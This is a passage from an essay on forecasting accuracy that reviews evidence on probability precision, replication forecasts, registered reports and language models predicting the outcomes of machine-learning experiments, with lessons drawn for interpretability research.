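Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to ten claims, of which six come true, and 90% to another ten, of which nine come true. Her Brier score is 0.165. If her forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of two equal bins, both probabilities become 75% and her score rises to 0.1875, which is 14% worse. Because she is calibrated, rounding raises her score by the average squared change in her probabilities, here 0.15² = 0.0225. Three bins change her forecasts to 50% and 83.3% and make her score 4% worse. With seven bins,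 they become 64.3% and 92.9%, and her score is only 0.8% worse.

Rounding can also improve a forecaster's score. If only seven of the ten claims at 90% had come true, rounding to two bins would have improved her score on those ten from 0.25 to 0.21. The tournament data could therefore have supported the critics.

The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average across the questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year.

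| | Original Brier score | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31% (22%) | 12% (7%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15% (10%) | 6% (4%) | 0.5% (0.2%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 49% (30%) | 18% (11%) | 3.3% (2.4%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562% (142%) | 236% (55%) | 40% (10%) |

The medians are a better guide than the huge percentages for superforecasters, which come from questions on which they were almost perfect. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but an increase of only 0.06.

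Sorting forecasts into two or three categories clearly discards information, even for untrained people, but seven categories keep nearly all of what ordinary forecasters know. Lowenthal's 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 both fall into the bin that runs from 57% to 71% when there are seven. Rounding the forecasts in that bin made scores 2.3% worse on average for all forecasters and 7.0% worse for superforecasters. The distinction therefore reflects more than conviction, but it adds little accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used 60% and 70% equally often would score only about 1% worse after merging them.

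The critics have a better case for extreme probabilities. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below 15% or above 85%, rounding them into seven bins improved the median score slightly, and by 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Rounding superforecasters' extreme probabilities made their scores worse under both scoring rules, so those probabilities were mostly justified.

An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), breaks down the losses by time horizon, using 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. The table gives medians, and its short-term rows leave out near-certain forecasts from a question's last two weeks. Including those forecasts would have made the losses look even larger.

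| | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, up to 29 days ahead | 42% | 12% | 2.6% |
| All forecasters, 83 days or more | 12% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, up to 29 days ahead | 757% | 312% | 41% |
| Superforecasters, 83 days or more | 63% | 21% | 6% |

Precision helps less when forecasting events further in the future. For ordinary forecasters at the longer horizon, the 0.7% loss from using seven equal bins was too small to distinguish from zero. The tournament had no questions with horizons of several years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined judgements about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and describes predictability as tending to decline with time, but at a rate that varies.

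### Whether rounding measures precision

In an online discussion, *precision of sets of forecasts*, one participant dismissed methods that rely on rounding as "hot flaming garbage". Another replied that the effect of rounding depends on the scoring rule. Rounding 50.4% to 50% hardly matters under any common rule. Rounding 0.4% to 0% barely changes the Brier score, but it makes the logarithmic penalty infinite if the event happens.

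The result also depends on where the bins lie. The official US scheme of 2015 also has seven categories, but the outermost ones are only about five percentage points wide. Rounding into those categories worsened superforecasters' scores by 6% on average, compared with 40% for seven equal bins. The number of categories people can use therefore doesn't fully describe their precision. Using each bin's midpoint also matters, because a reader who knows that an analyst's "remote" usually means 2% won't take it as 7%. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding each forecast to the average forecast in its bin and still found that accuracy fell.

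They estimated how many bins forecasters could use by finding the smallest number at which rounding no longer caused a statistically significant loss. The average was 6.1 bins per question, and superforecasters could individually use 11.3. In the 2015 draft, the average for all individuals was 3.8. A loss can fail to reach significance because the person made too few forecasts, so this average doesn't show that most people can distinguish only about four levels of probability.

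Suppose a calibrated person states p and rounding changes this to r. Her expected score gets worse by (r − p)². On a single question, however, luck makes the change in her score vary with a standard deviation of 2|r − p|√(p(1 − p)). The average loss reaches two standard errors only after about

n = 16p(1 − p)/(r − p)²

independent forecasts. If rounding turns 60% into 75%, this is about 170 forecasts. If it turns 60% into 64.3%, as seven bins do, it is about 2,100. A researcher with forty settled forecasts would almost certainly fail such a test, even if every digit she wrote was meaningful.

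People's estimates probably contain random error that shrinks as they become more skilled, rather than falling into a fixed set of bins. One can look for this error by adding random noise to a set of forecasts and checking how much it takes to make the score clearly worse. This method avoids arbitrary bin boundaries, but small samples remain a problem.

For someone recording guesses about attention heads, this dispute matters less than how much accuracy she could lose. Rounding to the nearest 10% changes a probability by at most five percentage points, so if she is calibrated, it adds at most 0.0025 to her expected Brier score per forecast. Saying 90% when the true rate is 70% adds 0.04, sixteen times as much. She can safely write 50% instead of 52%, and whether her 90% should be 70% matters more. Tournament forecasters, who could use any whole percentage, chose multiples of ten about half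 the time.

### What numbers do to readers

Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, analysts disagreed about whether he was there. According to an interview broadcast by KUER (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60% and others put it at 40%. President Obama afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation". He evidently didn't consider the evidence conclusive, but he approved the raid.

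*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports a preregistered experiment on how numeric probabilities affect readers. The participants were 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities either as words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to get more information.

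Numbers made people less ready to act and more willing to wait, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they created an illusion of rigour. In the online group, numbers reduced support for acting by 0.45 points. Among the officials the average reduction was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Among a further 199 officials, who each read only one version of the hostage story, numbers lowered support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

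This is good evidence against the fear that numbers push readers into action, but it doesn't show that numbers make them more careful, because the two versions of the story may not have described the same risks. The numerical version gave the mission a 35% chance of harming civilians, while the verbal version called this "unlikely". An earlier review of how people interpret such words put "unlikely" at about 16%. It put "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%, where the numerical version had 65% and 80%. A reader who understood the words this way would have given the rescue a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% for a reader of the numbers. Part of the extra caution may therefore have been a sensible response to worse odds.

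A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Most people would give 50% to a fair coin landing heads with full confidence, while a researcher might give 50% to a hypothesis about an attention head because she has barely studied it. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates probability from three other things an analyst can report: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information would change the estimate.

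Interpretability researchers can often calculate the last of these. In the copy-score example near the start, a pass would raise the researcher's probability from 60% to 93%, and a failure would lower it to 14%. If she reports those figures beside the 60%, readers are unlikely to mistake it for a settled measurement.

### What stating numbers does to judgement

The second experiment by Friedman and colleagues gives more support to the critics. The same 208 officials and another 1,561 people recruited online judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants, chosen at random, could answer with any percentage, while the others chose from seven expressions.

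To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories and gave each category the same numerical value for both groups. The comparison therefore shows whether people judge differently when they answer in numbers, without crediting them for finer distinctions.

People who answered in numbers had worse Brier scores than those who answered in words, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants. They also gave more extreme answers. The officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. When the researchers adjusted for the harm done by this extra confidence, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

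The size of the effect depends on what the words are taken to mean. Participants may have used "remote" only for probabilities well below 14%, the upper limit the researchers had set for it. Scoring the words by their usual meanings reduced the gap to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants, but it was still statistically significant.

Most of the harm came from participants who judged badly anyway. Without the worst quarter of participants, the original gap fell to 5% for officials and 3% for online participants. The better half of each group showed no significant difference. The researchers suspect that low motivation was part of the problem and that training would reduce it. Participants received no training in the study and had no chance to learn from their scores.

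For beginners, the harm from answering in numbers looks larger than the benefit of using more precise ones. In the rounding study, an untrained forecaster working alone gained about 0.5% from using exact percentages instead of seven bins. In this experiment, answering in numbers made the average participant's score at least 4% worse. Superforecasters gained much more from precision, and the better participants in the experiment suffered no clear harm. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different effects, with different people and questions. Still, a newcomer to interpretability who writes 95% beside her favourite hypothesis could well be making her judgement worse. She might do better with a few broad numerical categories that stop at 10% and 90%, which could still be scored, though none of these studies tested that format.

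### Training and feedback

The Good Judgment Project also ran randomised experiments on how to improve forecasts. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained people who worked alone. Training improved Brier scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and by 6% to 7% in the next two. In the second year, the average fell from about 0.195 to 0.17. (These scores are half the published figures, because the project used Brier's original scale.) The benefit came partly from reducing overconfidence and lasted throughout a tournament of about nine months. The benefit is about as large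 as the harm from answering in numbers.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used. Those who cited comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, made the most accurate forecasts. The choice of principles was not randomised, and questions with obvious comparison classes may have been easier.

Working in teams also helped. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned people to work alone or with others. In the second year, untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.195 in the middle weeks of a question, while trained people in teams averaged 0.14. The first year's top forecasters, whom the researchers had put together in elite teams, averaged 0.095. They didn't fall back towards the average, as they should have if their earlier success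 had been luck.

The effect of feedback is less clear. All forecasters could see their own scores, so there was no comparison group without feedback. Returning forecasters had already received a year of feedback, but Chang and colleagues found no significant advantage from experience alone. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained returners had the same average score. In the third, the returners did slightly worse, although the newcomers included experienced forecasters from rival teams.

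Chang and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which feedback improved calibration and resolution. In three of the tournament's four years, people who updated their forecasts on a question more often were also more accurate, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. A researcher who records probabilities and glances at her score once a year shouldn't expect that alone to improve her forecasts much.

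### How much carries over to interpretability

IARPA required every question to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome later. Forecasts in ordinary intelligence work are less precise. The 2015 draft cites a study of 2,897 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports, a third of which were too vague to score. Forecasts of experimental results can meet IARPA's standard if they have a clear pass mark, but credences in mechanisms also need a rule for deciding whether the proposed mechanism is right.

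Tournament forecasters also had many more chances to learn than interpretability researchers have had. In the draft's data, they answered an average of 93 questions each, while Zhu's 27 scorable predictions are an unusually large set for an interpretability researcher. Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, but experiments on a network settle forecasts much faster. Interpretability researchers could therefore catch up quickly if they routinely made small forecasts.

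The tournament evidence applies less directly to credences in mechanisms, because these are about what a network is like now and the tournament asked only about future events. Friedman, Baker and colleagues expect that people can judge the present at least as precisely as the future, but they had no data to check this. The factual questions in the 2017 experiment are a closer match, and in that experiment stating numbers increased overconfidence.

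The advice to start from similar past cases is also harder to follow in interpretability. A geopolitical forecaster can count how often leaders in comparable countries have lost office. Interpretability has few such counts, and they vary widely. 37% of Zhu's predictions held, while 79% of those by Agarwal and colleagues passed. A researcher's starting probability for a new prediction would therefore depend heavily on which set she considered similar. Her own past predictions, sorted by type of experiment, would be a better guide.

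The tournament results are weak evidence of how well people forecast their own work. Few of the volunteers probably had a personal stake in whether North Korea tested a bomb, but a researcher who has spent weeks on a hypothesis usually wants it to be true, and she also chooses the experiment that will test it. A colleague with no stake in the hypothesis could independently forecast the same experiments. Comparing their scores over a few dozen experiments might show whether the researcher's attachment is distorting her forecasts.

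## Forecasting replications and experiments in other sciences

Forecasts of replications are a closer comparison for interpretability than geopolitical forecasts, because they are about whether a published scientific claim will hold up when researchers test it again with new data. The largest collection of replication forecasts comes from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme that DARPA, a US defence research agency, began funding in 2019. The main results came out in April 2026. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, reports that 865 researchers took part in the programme (*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

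### How SCORE tested published claims

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes how claims were chosen for replication. The SCORE team took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields such as psychology, economics, education and criminology. The team made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication, using only claims originally reported as positive results. Selection was random up to this point, but researchers then chose studies they had the skills and resources to repeat. They began replications for 198 papers and finished them for 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample and 35% of the finished replications.

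A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the 274 claims replicated. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples explain few of the failures. The effects were weaker in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

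### Deliberation and markets

Two independent teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. One team, repliCATS, used structured group discussion. Each participant read the paper, privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that the claim would replicate, and explained their reasons. Group members then saw one another's answers, discussed them and privately revised their own. The team combined the revised estimates mathematically.

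The other team, Replication Markets, let people trade contracts that paid out if a claim replicated. A trader who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of replicating will buy at 55 cents on the dollar, which pushes the price up. The team read the market price as a probability. It also ran surveys, scoring each answer against other participants' answers after correcting for the estimated bias in those answers (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). This method, a form of peer prediction, let the team pay survey participants without waiting for the replications.

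*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications, counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. By the median measure, the markets were right on about 73% of the claims and repliCATS on 68%. By the best measure, the figures were 76% and 78% (the center's announcement gives these two in the opposite order). The best results differ by a single claim, 28 right answers against 29. Someone tossing a coin would get 27 or more right less than 1% of the time, so the forecasters had some ability to predict replication. The New York Times (2026) reports 132 replications, which would make the evidence stronger.

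These success rates don't show whether the forecasters were calibrated. Suppose three people each get 27 of the 37 claims right. The first says 73% when she expects a replication to succeed and 27% when she expects it to fail, the second says 55% and 45%, and the third says 99% and 1%. All three have a success rate of 73%, but their Brier scores are 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26, and the third is worse than the 0.25 she would have gotten by saying 50% every time.

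The paper's other main measure, the AUC, has the same limitation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed, and it was 0.76 for both methods. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged, because it depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. SCORE's headline figures are therefore evidence of resolution. Two smaller studies provide more evidence about calibration because they compare average forecasts with outcomes.

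### Expecting too many successes

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to predict the outcomes of replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications. Forecasters could read the original articles and the replication plans, and completed a survey before trading in a market.

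In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), a group of undergraduates and a group made up mostly of graduate students and working researchers went through the repliCATS procedure. A separate market covered the same claims. Researchers later completed 29 replications with enough data to be informative.

| Forecasts | Replicated | Average forecast | Right side of 50% | Correlation with outcome |
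|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 classic experiments, market | 57% | 70% | 64% | 0.43 |
| 28 classic experiments, survey | 57% | 65% | 64% | 0.26 |
| 29 COVID-19 claims, market | 66% | 62% | 69% | 0.41 |
| 29 COVID-19 claims, experienced group | 66% | 65% | 61% | 0.25 |
| 29 COVID-19 claims, undergraduates | 66% | 69% | 69% | 0.18 |

The market forecast for the classic experiments was about 20 successes, and there were 16. That gap could easily be due to chance in such a small study. But Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier projects in which market forecasts of the replication rate were 14 percentage points too high and survey forecasts were 12 points too high. People who judge published claims one at a time therefore seem to expect too many to hold up, although the COVID-19 study is an exception.

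The optimism made the forecasts noticeably worse. The market's Brier score for the classic experiments was 0.22. Subtracting 13 points from every price would have lowered it by 0.13², to about 0.20. The survey scored 0.24, hardly better than the 0.245 from forecasting 57% for every experiment. The market and the survey each put 18 of the 28 experiments on the right side of 50%, while predicting success every time would have been right for 16.

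The experienced group in the COVID-19 study resembled Ben, the invented forecaster who gave every attention head the same probability. Its average forecast was almost exactly right, but its forecasts barely distinguished the claims that replicated from those that failed. For both groups, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was too weak to rule out chance.

That study's main measure of accuracy was one minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The two groups averaged 0.57 and 0.58, and the market averaged 0.61. Forecasting a 100% chance of replication for every claim would have scored 0.66.

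The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the experienced group and the undergraduates, although they had expected the experienced group to do better. The experienced participants knew more about statistics and had published an average of eight papers, but few could have been experts on topics as narrow as humour in Italy during lockdown. After the discussion, the undergraduates changed their estimates more and became more confident.

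A simple rule based on the original p-values did as well as any of the human methods. The market for the COVID-19 claims opened at prices based on these p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could have produced a result at least as strong. These prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the claims. After trading, the figure was 69%. The difference is only two claims, but it gives no sign that trading improved the forecasts. In the earlier pooled data, 74% of results with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values.

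### What experts expected in 2019

Before SCORE's forecasters looked at individual claims, Gordon and colleagues asked them what share of the claims would replicate. The average answer from 226 people was 49%, and the market's closing price was 48%. Seven years later, the measured replication rate was 49.3% of papers. Gordon and colleagues had suggested that asking directly about the overall rate might avoid the optimism that affects forecasts of single claims. The result fits their suggestion, but earlier replication projects had also found rates near one half, so the forecasters may have repeated a number they knew.

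The forecasters were right about the overall replication rate, but the replications did not support the differences they predicted between fields and publication years. They expected the rate to be highest in economics (58%) and lowest in psychology and education (42% each). People interested in economics were more optimistic about economics than others were. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which brings SCORE's measures together, the estimated rate is highest in education (63%) and lowest in economics (43%). This reversal may not be real, because only 13 education papers and 24 economics papers had finished replications, and the differences between fields were well within the range of chance. The forecasters also expected newer papers to replicate more often, with rates rising from 43% for 2009–2010 to 55% for 2017–2018, but the replications showed no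 significant trend.

We can tell which of these results were surprising only because someone had recorded what people expected. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt published "Predict science to improve science" in *Science*. Researchers now collect forecasts of new results as well as replications, and Chandrashekar and colleagues write that forecasts of new results are also positively associated with outcomes. Gordon and colleagues mention several uses for such forecasts, including choosing which hypotheses to test and measuring how novel a result is.

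The logarithmic score is a simple measure of surprise. If colleagues gave an outcome a 10% chance and it happened, the surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If they gave it 60%, the surprise is 0.5. Forecasts collected from ten colleagues the day before the discovery would have shown whether the rest of the field was as surprised as Wang and colleagues by the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues could also have used them to answer readers who found the result obvious afterwards.

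### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

SCORE also funded automated forecasting systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems failed to distinguish replicable claims from the rest. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a three-round public competition on the same problem. Teams received the text of each claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value, and their programs had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate.

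| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replicated, bottom fifth of forecasts | – | 33% | 29% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team in the first round did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The teams did beat random numbers, but picking each probability at random between 0 and 1 gives an expected Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. About half the claims replicated, regardless of the probability the teams' programs had given them.

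The organisers then released the first-round outcomes, which the teams could use to train their programs. In the second round, all 15 teams beat 0.25 with their best model. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median share of claims with forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The comparison slightly favours the teams because it uses each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known. The Center for Open Science said that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 before they could help much with evaluating research.

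In the third round, the programs still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but their calibration got worse. The claims they rated most likely to replicate did so far less often than they forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests this was partly because the base rate, the share of all claims that replicate, fell. The teams knew that 52% and 55% of claims had replicated in the first two rounds and may have anchored their forecasts on those figures, but only 46% replicated in the third.

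If a program's forecasts average 55% and 46% of the claims replicate, correcting that mistake by lowering every forecast by nine points would improve its Brier score by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could move a team from just above 0.25 to just below it, but it's too small to explain the several much higher scores, which were probably due more to overconfidence about individual claims.

The base rate may have been right. In the third round 19 of 41 claims replicated, and the rate from the earlier rounds predicts about 22. A shortfall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. But the claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and those in the third came from a separate project on health behaviour, where the true rate could well be lower. The programs did best in the round where they had recent outcomes from the same source to learn from.

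### Registered reports and the share of positive results

A base rate is misleading if it comes from a literature that leaves out failures. In a registered report, before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to accept it. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that acceptance guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

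*An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) measured the difference this makes. It compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers, drawn at random from papers presented as hypothesis tests in 633 journals. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The most likely reasons for the gap are that ordinary journals rarely publish failed hypotheses and that researchers can adjust their analyses until they get a positive result. But the two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers who expect a negative result have more reason to choose a registered report, which guarantees publication. Registered reports also include many replications, though the gap remained nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues left these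 out.

Studies that count weaker forms of preregistration find smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of other studies. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included some registered reports, so the effect of a dated plan without a journal's commitment to publish may be smaller still.

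A forecaster who takes her base rate from ordinary papers will make a large error. If she gives 96% to hypotheses of which 44% turn out to be right, her expected Brier score is 0.52, whereas giving them 44% would score 0.25. Interpretability papers rarely mention failed guesses either, so a newcomer who reads them will also overestimate how often guesses succeed.

### Agreed tests and known base rates

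Replication forecasters had two advantages that a researcher with a new mechanistic hypothesis usually lacks. The first was an agreed test. They knew before forecasting that success meant a significant effect in the original direction. The choice of test mattered, because when the SCORE team applied 13 criteria to its replications, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. If the team had picked the criterion afterwards, a forecast of 49% could have looked much too high or much too low.

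A claim can also pass one kind of check and fail another. SCORE separated replication from reproduction, which repeats the original analysis on the original data, and from robustness, which is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data agree. The correlations between these three measures were modest, from −0.23 to 0.30. Someone who predicts that a circuit "will hold up" therefore needs to say whether another team will run the same code, try new prompts or use a different attribution method.

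The second advantage was the base rate, which was near one half in several large projects. Interpretability has no comparable figure. A researcher who applied the 79% pass rate of Agarwal and colleagues to each of Zhu's predictions, of which 37% held, would have a Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for forecasting 37% for each. The difference of 0.18 is about twenty times the most that the wrong base rate could have added to a team's score in the third round of the Challenge.

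Forecasters also have less information about a new hypothesis than about a replication, for which they already have a result, a sample size and a p-value. The COVID-19 study cites an earlier project in which experts forecast 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings. Both the surveys and the markets were right only half the time. Twenty-two tests are too few to show that experts know nothing about such questions, but the result is a reason not to apply SCORE's 76% and 78% to untested hypotheses. Some interpretability forecasts are more like forecasts of replications. For example, researchers might predict whether an attention head that copies names in one model has a counterpart in a slightly larger one. The effect is already known, and they could collect a base rate for how often such counterparts exist.

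SCORE's design suggests a way to estimate a base rate. The programme collected forecasts for thousands of claims and planned to test only about 5% of them. A team with 400 explanations of SAE features could choose 40 at random and test them thoroughly. It could then use the share that passed to estimate the base rate for the rest, with a standard error of at most eight percentage points. The team would need to choose at random because the features that are easiest to test may also have the best explanations. It would need to repeat the process for a different model or a different kind of feature.

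Even without a measured base rate, a researcher can check herself for the optimism that affects replication forecasts. Before giving a probability for each of twenty guesses, she can write down how many she expects to be right. If she writes 10 but her probabilities add up to 14, the two answers contradict each other, and the replication studies give some reason to trust the 10.

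## AI systems that state probabilities about experiments and mechanisms

A careful check of one probability category, such as 70%, requires about 170 forecasts. A researcher who makes twenty forecasts a month would need most of a year to collect them, even if she gave every forecast the same probability. An AI system can make that many in an afternoon. AI agents also propose and run machine-learning experiments, so the outcomes needed to score the forecasts are available quickly too.

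### Forecasts for 269 machine-learning ideas

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five language models predict the effect of changes to working programs. The programs were for eight small tasks from past competitions, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs or predicting taxi fares in New York. Three models proposed the changes, wrote the code and ran it. The researchers asked for improvements for half the ideas and, to get enough outcomes of both kinds, for changes that looked reasonable but would make the score worse for the rest. They dropped 19 of the 288 ideas because a run failed or a prediction was missing. Each forecasting model saw the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score.

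The tasks use different measures, so the researchers divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. The table gives their results. The last column is calculated from the R² and slope columns.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope of predicted on actual change | Slope of actual on predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
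| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the points lie on a straight line. The best model, Opus 5.5, has an R² of 0.49, so its predictions account for about half the variance in outcomes. Halving every prediction would leave R² unchanged, so it measures how well a model separates good ideas from bad ones, much as resolution does for probabilities. If a researcher could run only one of many ideas, and the changes followed a normal distribution, picking the one Opus 5.5 rated highest would give her on average 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best idea.

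Getting the direction right 82% of the time is useful, but less impressive than it sounds. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would have been right up to 57% of the time. For ideas meant to help or to harm, a stronger baseline is to predict the effect the proposing model intended. That would have been right in at most about 74% of cases, which is better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did as forecasters. Many changes were also so small that their direction may have been due to chance.

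The slope shows whether the predictions have the right size. When the actual improvement was 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. This doesn't by itself justify scaling the predictions up. The largest changes are partly due to luck, which no forecaster can foresee, so even a calibrated forecaster will underestimate them.

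For numerical forecasts, calibration means that ideas with a predicted change of 1σ produce an average change of 1σ, so the slope of actual on predicted change is 1. The researchers used the reverse slope, of predicted on actual change. The two slopes multiply to R², so a calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a reverse slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5 had 0.61, so its predictions were somewhat too large. When it predicted an improvement of 1σ, the average improvement was about 0.8σ. The other four models' predictions were even more inflated.

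None of the models gave a probability, but one can estimate the probability of an improvement from the same figures. If the changes followed a normal distribution, outcomes would scatter around 0.8 times Opus 5.5's prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71σ. A predicted improvement of 0.5σ would then mean a 71% chance of some improvement, and a predicted improvement of 1σ would mean an 87% chance. These probabilities are rough because the actual changes bunch around zero, with a few very large ones.

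Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would lower the score by 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. The predictions showed no sign of bias towards the models' own ideas, which may give the models an advantage over a researcher who has spent weeks on a hypothesis.

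Each idea ran only once, so some of the variance the models failed to predict may be noise. But mixing good ideas with deliberately bad ones probably raised R², because a wide spread of outcomes is easier to predict. The study had no human forecasters.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), did compare a trained system with people. The task was to choose which of two ideas from a conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The system combined GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that finds and summarises related papers.

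On 1,585 newer pairs, the system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right only 51.9% of the time. The scoring behind that figure was a little strict, because the researchers asked every question twice with the ideas in opposite order and counted the answer as wrong if the two choices differed. Still, training improved accuracy a lot. Programs that forecast replications also did much better once their developers could train them on past outcomes.

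For the human comparison, 25 language processing researchers judged 45 pairs from a difficult part of the test set. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after scoring, raises the human result to 27 (60%). The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is small enough to be luck, and its lead over the best experts is only two pairs. But the panels showed no sign that they could predict results in their own field. They were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

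Many failed ideas go unpublished, so Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time. The system gave no probabilities with its choices. Assigning a 77% probability to every choice would give an expected Brier score of 0.18 on pairs like those in the main test, but a researcher still wouldn't know which choices to trust.

### Experts who knew which outcomes they could predict

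In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models can identify which of their own predictions are reliable. They wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using papers that appeared after March 2025. One question was how two species of capuchin monkey, when given food puzzles, would compare in solving them and in tolerating one another. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a short explanation.

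Fifteen models and a group of experts, most with doctorates, answered the questions. They also gave ratings from 1 to 5, including for their confidence and for how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

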